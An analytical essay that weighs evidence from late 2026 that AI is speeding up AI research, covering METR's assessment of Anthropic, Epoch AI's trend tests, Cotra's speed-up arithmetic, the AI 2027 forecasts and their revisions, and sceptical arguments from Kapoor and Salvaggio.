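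*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the measure, which METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. (The article attributes the four-month doubling to METR's original plot, which actually showed seven months.) The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful evaluations is part of AI research, so faster growth on checkable tasks doesn't mean models are improving equally fast at all research work.

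### Testing for a change of slope

Noisy data often seem to bend somewhere, and a flexible curve will fit past results at least as well as a straight line. Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results that it had not used to fit them. In April 2026, it compared eight curves on four measures of ability. They ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The test worked as follows:

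1. Fit each curve to the early data. For the ECI, this meant results up to June 2024.
2. Predict the results of the next six months and measure the error.
3. Add one more result to the early data and repeat until the data run out.
4. Compare the average errors, then leave out individual results to see whether a different curve would win.

The ECI, METR's time horizon and the index of mathematical ability all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the trends across all three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

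The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy.

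Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once and then held steady or kept getting faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes using the ECI to detect rapid accelerations, but Epoch AI notes that the paper considers only a single breakpoint, and real accelerations might be more gradual.

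### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Epoch's test dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The evidence for a later acceleration, caused mainly by AI, comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

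METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the growth of AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
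| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because it assumes the main analysis is right. Other choices of analysis lower the estimate to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR found no bottlenecks, such as limits on computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. AI working without people was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's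 researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic, which could redact anything not already public, redacted most of the key evidence. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

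METR disclosed other possible problems. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR could also lose future access if it criticised the redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The assessment is still better evidence than the company's own announcements because METR saw private data and reached its own conclusions. But accepting the 80% figure means relying almost entirely on METR's judgement, since the public version leaves out most of the reasons for it.

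### Below two or about two?

In its public risk report of August 2026, three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic judged that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's private central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report understated the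 acceleration overall.

Part of the disagreement could come from measuring different things. METR compared recent progress with past progress, while Anthropic compared its research with how fast it would have gone without AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

On this reading, total progress is close to double the past rate, but AI alone has not doubled it. The past rate may already have included some help from AI, so the figure could be slightly higher.

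The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold that it had just told investors it "may imminently meet".

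### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra also worked out that AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the rate of progress, because researchers' work is only one of the inputs.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute:

m = 1 + (G − 1) / s

For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast if algorithms had supplied two-thirds of past progress, or 3 times as fast if they had supplied half. Cotra estimated that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

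Like Davidson and Houlden, Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speed-up of labour has to keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. (The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration measures whether AI can supply that growth by itself.) Cotra roughly guessed that after several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up would be about tenfold.

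This last step depends on the returns to research effort, r. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year but has grown at 2.5 times that rate for three months, making it about 1.5 times as high as it would otherwise have been. With an r of 1, maintaining the new rate takes 1.5 times the research input, which requires 1.5², or about 2.3, times the labour if experiment compute is unchanged. The labour speed-up must therefore rise from 6.3 to about 14. With an r of 2, it must rise only to about 9.

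The earlier steps are just as sensitive. The table changes one assumption at a time, except where stated, and leaves out the last step:

| Assumption | Speed-up of algorithms | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles, algorithms supplied two-thirds of it, labour and compute count equally | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Algorithms supplied half of past progress | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| AI caused only 80% of the extra progress | 2.2 | 4.8 |
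| Progress is 1.4 times as fast, and AI caused 80% of the increase | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 2.5 | 21 |

In Redwood Research's essay on Anthropic's staff poll, Ryan Greenblatt considered the last two exponents somewhat plausible. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable figure, but the range is very wide.

Cotra found this result surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their speed-up from the latest internal models at about 12 times. The match adds little support, since people have badly misjudged such speed-ups before. The calculation also assumes that AI doubled the pace of progress, so it can't be evidence of a doubling. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up for Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.5 times. Under the assumptions in the table's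 first row, that implies overall progress was only about 1.4 times as fast, which would count against a doubling. However, Anthropic's internal models have improved since then.

### Other explanations for the faster trend

Apart from AI's help, the obvious explanation for faster progress was more compute, but METR said it could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This is one of its more dependable conclusions, because computing power is comparatively easy to count and METR had the internal figures. Other non-AI causes remain possible. Anthropic could have used more compute for experiments, bought better data, or moved training compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning while total training compute grew no faster.

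A single unusually good model can also make a trend look steeper. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, it scored well above the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that this might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and was catching up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was a much larger model. A company that trains one extra-large model gets some of its future progress early and can't keep repeating the jump.

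Anthropic's own figures allow a rough check. Its earlier trend was about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. If nothing else had changed, this jump would have raised growth to about 1.4 times the old rate for one year, after which growth would have returned to normal. That is well below 1.9, so the later models must also have contributed. Claude Opus 4.7, the next model Anthropic released, was only about one point above the old trend, but it was less capable than Mythos, so it is weak evidence about the frontier.

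Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise grew at an unchanged rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes this hard to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But unreleased models can also bias the estimate. If older models are dated by release and the newest data include models not yet released, the newest scores appear earlier than they would have under the old rule. A three-month difference would add a quarter of a year's progress to the latest year, making steady growth look 1.25 times as fast. Dating every model by when it finished training would remove this problem.

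Tuning to benchmarks is harder to assess. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and it gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, making the recent growth look faster by comparison, in which case 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide and 1.9 the better estimate. Independent tests of old and new models on fresh tasks could help decide between these explanations. METR also says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which further complicates the comparison.

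The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index grew by 10 points a year in the first half of the baseline period and 20 in the second. New growth of 28.5 points a year would be 1.9 times the average rate of 15, but only 1.4 times the second-half rate. METR acknowledges that the historical rate it used may have been unusually slow. The choice of baseline also affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. By Cotra's account, the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much, which is harder to reach than twice the average rate.

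Based on the public figures, none of these explanations accounts for the whole change, but several smaller effects could together explain it. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on well-specified tasks. The evidence that they are improving twice as fast is weaker, and the public evidence that AI caused most of the increase is weaker still.

### Benchmarks and everyday research tasks

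Faster progress on benchmarks might not mean equally fast progress on real research tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tasks with records from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's figures imply that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, and those at Google on tasks of about 9 minutes. For the same models, estimates based on ECI scores and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that the task length at which OpenAI's agents reach 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would predict.

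The gap depends partly on how often short tasks fail. Real requests can be unclear or impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons, regardless of length, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. In the example curve with k equal to 1, that shortens its 80% horizon from a quarter of its time horizon to a sixteenth. An 80% standard can therefore make a capable agent look much weaker on ordinary requests than on carefully checked benchmark tasks. But researchers also have to deal with those failures, which reduces how much the agent speeds up their work.

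The speed of improvement looks different at 50% success. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%. If we treat these as three-hour tasks and again use a k of 1, the time horizon rose from about 0.9 hours to 2.6 hours, doubling every four and a half months. That is close to METR's trend since 2023, although the horizon is far shorter than on METR's tasks. The estimate is rough, because a different k would change it and researchers may have delegated different work in October than in March.

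## Forecasts and expert judgement about acceleration

Any claim that the acceleration will continue rests partly on judgement. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from eight experts and ten superforecasters (METR, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 2025). The experts all had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and the superforecasters had excellent records in general forecasting contests.

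The participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would require much faster growth. In a hypothetical case where effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have grown a millionfold in total, so matching that in two years would require 1,000-fold growth a year.

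The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Participants then forecast again, supposing that AI had outdone human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts may already have expected such AI, or the median of their eight answers may hide individual changes. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected this to happen by 2027.

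The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap stayed wide even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. METR considers the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

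### Comparing the survey with later measurements

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before sounds like two-thirds of the way to the survey's threshold, but the two figures measure different things:

| | Survey question | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Effective compute | Anthropic's capability index |
| Earlier period | 2018 to the start of 2024 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
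| Faster period | Two years | About one year |
| Speed-up | 3 times | About 2 times |

The first difference may not matter much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the index rises by the same number of points each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor. If so, the index rises twice as fast when the exponential growth rate of effective compute doubles.

The earlier period matters more, because if models were already improving 1.5 times as fast in METR's baseline period as in 2018–2024 (again an invented figure), a further doubling would reach the threefold rate. But the rate has to average threefold over two years, so if the first year brings two years' worth of progress, the second has to bring four. Growth from any cause also counts towards the question, including growth from higher spending, so a threefold acceleration would not prove that AI had caused it.

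METR's later finding is a good reason to raise the survey's probabilities, but it isn't conclusive. The survey also can't be compared directly with Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under one year, because their estimate assumes that AI has already taken over all the research.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The most detailed dated forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assumed that a "superhuman coder" would arrive in March 2027 and estimated what would follow if training compute did not grow:

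| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Speed of algorithmic progress, relative to people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | – | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 times |

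For each step, they estimated how long people would need without AI, then shortened that time according to how much AI would help. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, they thought people would need about four years to get from one to the other. A speedup of 5 to 25 times would cut that to roughly two to ten months, and their simulation gave a median of about four months.

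The forecast has much weaker support for the later steps. Its 80% interval for the time people would need to complete the last step ran from 2.4 years to a million years. In a note added in December 2025, the forecasters said that the forecast relied substantially on intuition because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from.

The scenario was also faster than its writers expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the time that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, and suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

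### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly since then:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, by the group's model |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
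| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down |

The delay in December came mostly from correcting the model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the old version left out experiment compute and the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements, and a bug made it overstate how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. The new model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Newspapers reported the change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

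AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April revision to METR's faster time-horizon trend and to strong new coding models. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, but these barely changed the dates.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup they judged to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

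Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland and his co-authors mostly concluded that the model had been too slow. The possibility that the new estimate is too high also deserves some weight, because METR said an overall speed-up of only 1.3 would not surprise it. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be about 1.24.

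### Which predictions can be checked

None of the dates in the takeoff table has arrived, and they all depend on a superhuman coder in March 2027. If that milestone comes later, only the gaps between milestones can be tested. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have already checked their scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the forecast pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August to 70–90%, depending on the measures and how they combined them.

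AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The prediction that mattered most to the feedback loop was how much AI would help AI research, and the forecasters themselves put this at only 17% of the forecast. Much of the shortfall arose because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November, nine months later, they considered AI's help ahead of schedule. AI did improve in between, but the shift from far behind to ahead came largely from new estimates, which makes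 this measure a poor way to score a forecast.

The November forecast will be easier to judge than the 35–65% range, which fits either outcome. If no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the group will have been wrong about what it called likely.

### Clark's estimate and OpenAI's goal

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would train a more powerful successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the chance at 30% by 2027 and based his case mainly on benchmark trends. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives the 2028 figure as "60%+".

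If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the two numbers imply a chance in 2028, should it not have happened before, of:

(60% − 30%) / (100% − 30%) ≈ 43%

Clark therefore expected the yearly chance to rise. Under his strict definition, a system that needed a person to approve even one decision wouldn't qualify, however fast progress had become. In September 2026, Anthropic classed none of the research work it had measured as fully autonomous. Benchmarks are also an uncertain basis for the estimate because they mostly don't test how well a system chooses what to work on.

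OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described this as an internal target that the company might miss, according to The Gentle Light. OpenAI repeated the target in September 2026, when it announced that it had built its "research intern". A goal shows what a company is spending money on and what its leaders think is worth attempting, but it comes without a probability, so it shouldn't be averaged with forecasts. OpenAI also defined the intern milestone itself and was the judge of whether it had been reached. Unless outsiders agree on a test beforehand, a similar announcement in 2028 could be hard to interpret.

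### People and institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the day the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. *The missing quadrant* develops an argument from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

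One of their examples is that clinical trials would still take years even if AI found promising drugs much faster. They treat this as a reason to ask how trials could safely become quicker, rather than as proof that AI will achieve little.

Progress inside Anthropic could double even if other organisations adopt AI slowly. An AI company can adopt its own model within days, without waiting for a regulator or retraining a profession, so organisational delays may matter least in AI research. Someone who expects a software intelligence explosion could therefore still expect hospitals to change slowly.

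Kapoor and his co-authors challenge the feedback loop itself more narrowly. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that software can check and on open-ended ones, and most tests of self-improvement use the first kind. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR also found that models could not design a useful evaluation. These results are good evidence of a gap. Showing that it is growing would require repeating such tests on newer models, which Kapoor's team plans to do.

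### What "self" means in self-improvement

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) questions the concept because self-improvement requires a way to judge which outputs are better. Salvaggio argues that verifiable rewards provide this for code and mathematics, but that a model that gets better at these will not necessarily gain everything else it needs to improve itself.

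His second argument is that many copies of one model tend to make similar choices because they share the same training. He compares a closed loop of such copies to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Anthropic's study of weak teachers partly supports this. The agents did much worse when people gave them no separate starting directions, though they still outperformed the two researchers.

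AI research is not a fully closed loop either, because each experiment returns a result that the model did not write. A surprising result can change the direction of the work, but only if the agents respond to it. In the study Salvaggio relies on, agents worked on questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the people who had written those papers graded the work. The agents did well at the engineering but stuck with approaches that had plainly failed.

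His criticism therefore applies most strongly to full automation. AI can still speed up people's work if they keep choosing the goals and the checks, whether or not the result is called self-improvement.

### Disagreements about facts

One factual dispute is over how much AI already speeds up researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then became more doubtful. OpenAI had asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of experiment compute slows research to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former speed. The newer models would then make research about 1.17 times as fast and overall progress about 1.12 times as fast.

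OpenAI's figure of 1.12 is far below the speed-ups reported in Anthropic's informal polls, which reached 12 times. However, OpenAI's question compared new models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so the figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

The forecasters also disagree about what else could have caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli points out, not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. By the same formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI.

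A third dispute is about what happens after AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project expects expert-level ability in other fields to follow soon. Tadepalli replies that other fields may need data that AI companies can't easily collect, and that METR's report contains no evidence on this step.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of when full automation will happen from whether progress would then keep accelerating. He changed his view a lot on the first question and moderately on the second. In an earlier version of the post, he reasoned that a doubling of speed rules out the strictest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

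### Disagreements about definitions

Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because definitions differ. The AI Futures Project originally defined a superhuman AI researcher as a system that could match the best human researcher at 30 times the speed, with 30 times as many copies as the company had human researchers. By November 2026, the definition was roughly a system good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A system might meet one definition but not the other, so the dates in the table of revisions are not strictly comparable.

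The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation. In METR's pilot, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did, which probably explains some of their disagreement about energy use and disasters.

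*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events that people have in mind when they give a date for AI, from AI reaching a particular capability to AI affecting the physical world. Kapoor and colleagues mostly forecast physical effects, while the AI Futures Project mostly forecasts capabilities, so both could turn out to be right.

### How much agreement counts

Many of the people making these forecasts have something to gain from them. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its account of approaching self-improvement while preparing to sell shares to the public. A prediction of rapid progress can attract investors, but Anthropic also used the account to urge an industry-wide pause, which seems unlikely to help sell shares. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a slowdown, and Kapoor and his co-authors published their essay to launch a research organisation based on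 its argument. These interests are a reason to examine the evidence behind a forecast, though they don't make it wrong.

Selection also affects the forecasts. People who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to join an AI company or spend their time forecasting AI, so a consensus among AI company staff and forecasters partly reflects who chose to work on the subject. METR says that its eight experts are not representative of AI experts in general.

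Forecasters who rely on the same evidence can all be wrong at once. Suppose five forecasters each have an 80% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, there is only about a 6% chance that most of them are wrong. If all five follow one report that has an 80% chance of being right, there is a 20% chance that all of them are wrong.

Many of the forecasts that changed in November 2026 did so in response to METR's report, including, by Mowshowitz's account, those of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought that people should have changed their minds months earlier. Most of the AI Futures Project's several methods pointed to 2027, but they relied heavily on METR's report and on figures from Anthropic.

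The sceptics share evidence too. Salvaggio cites a study for its finding that agents stuck with failed approaches, and Kapoor and his co-authors cite the same study for the rejected papers, so the two essays count as one experimental result.
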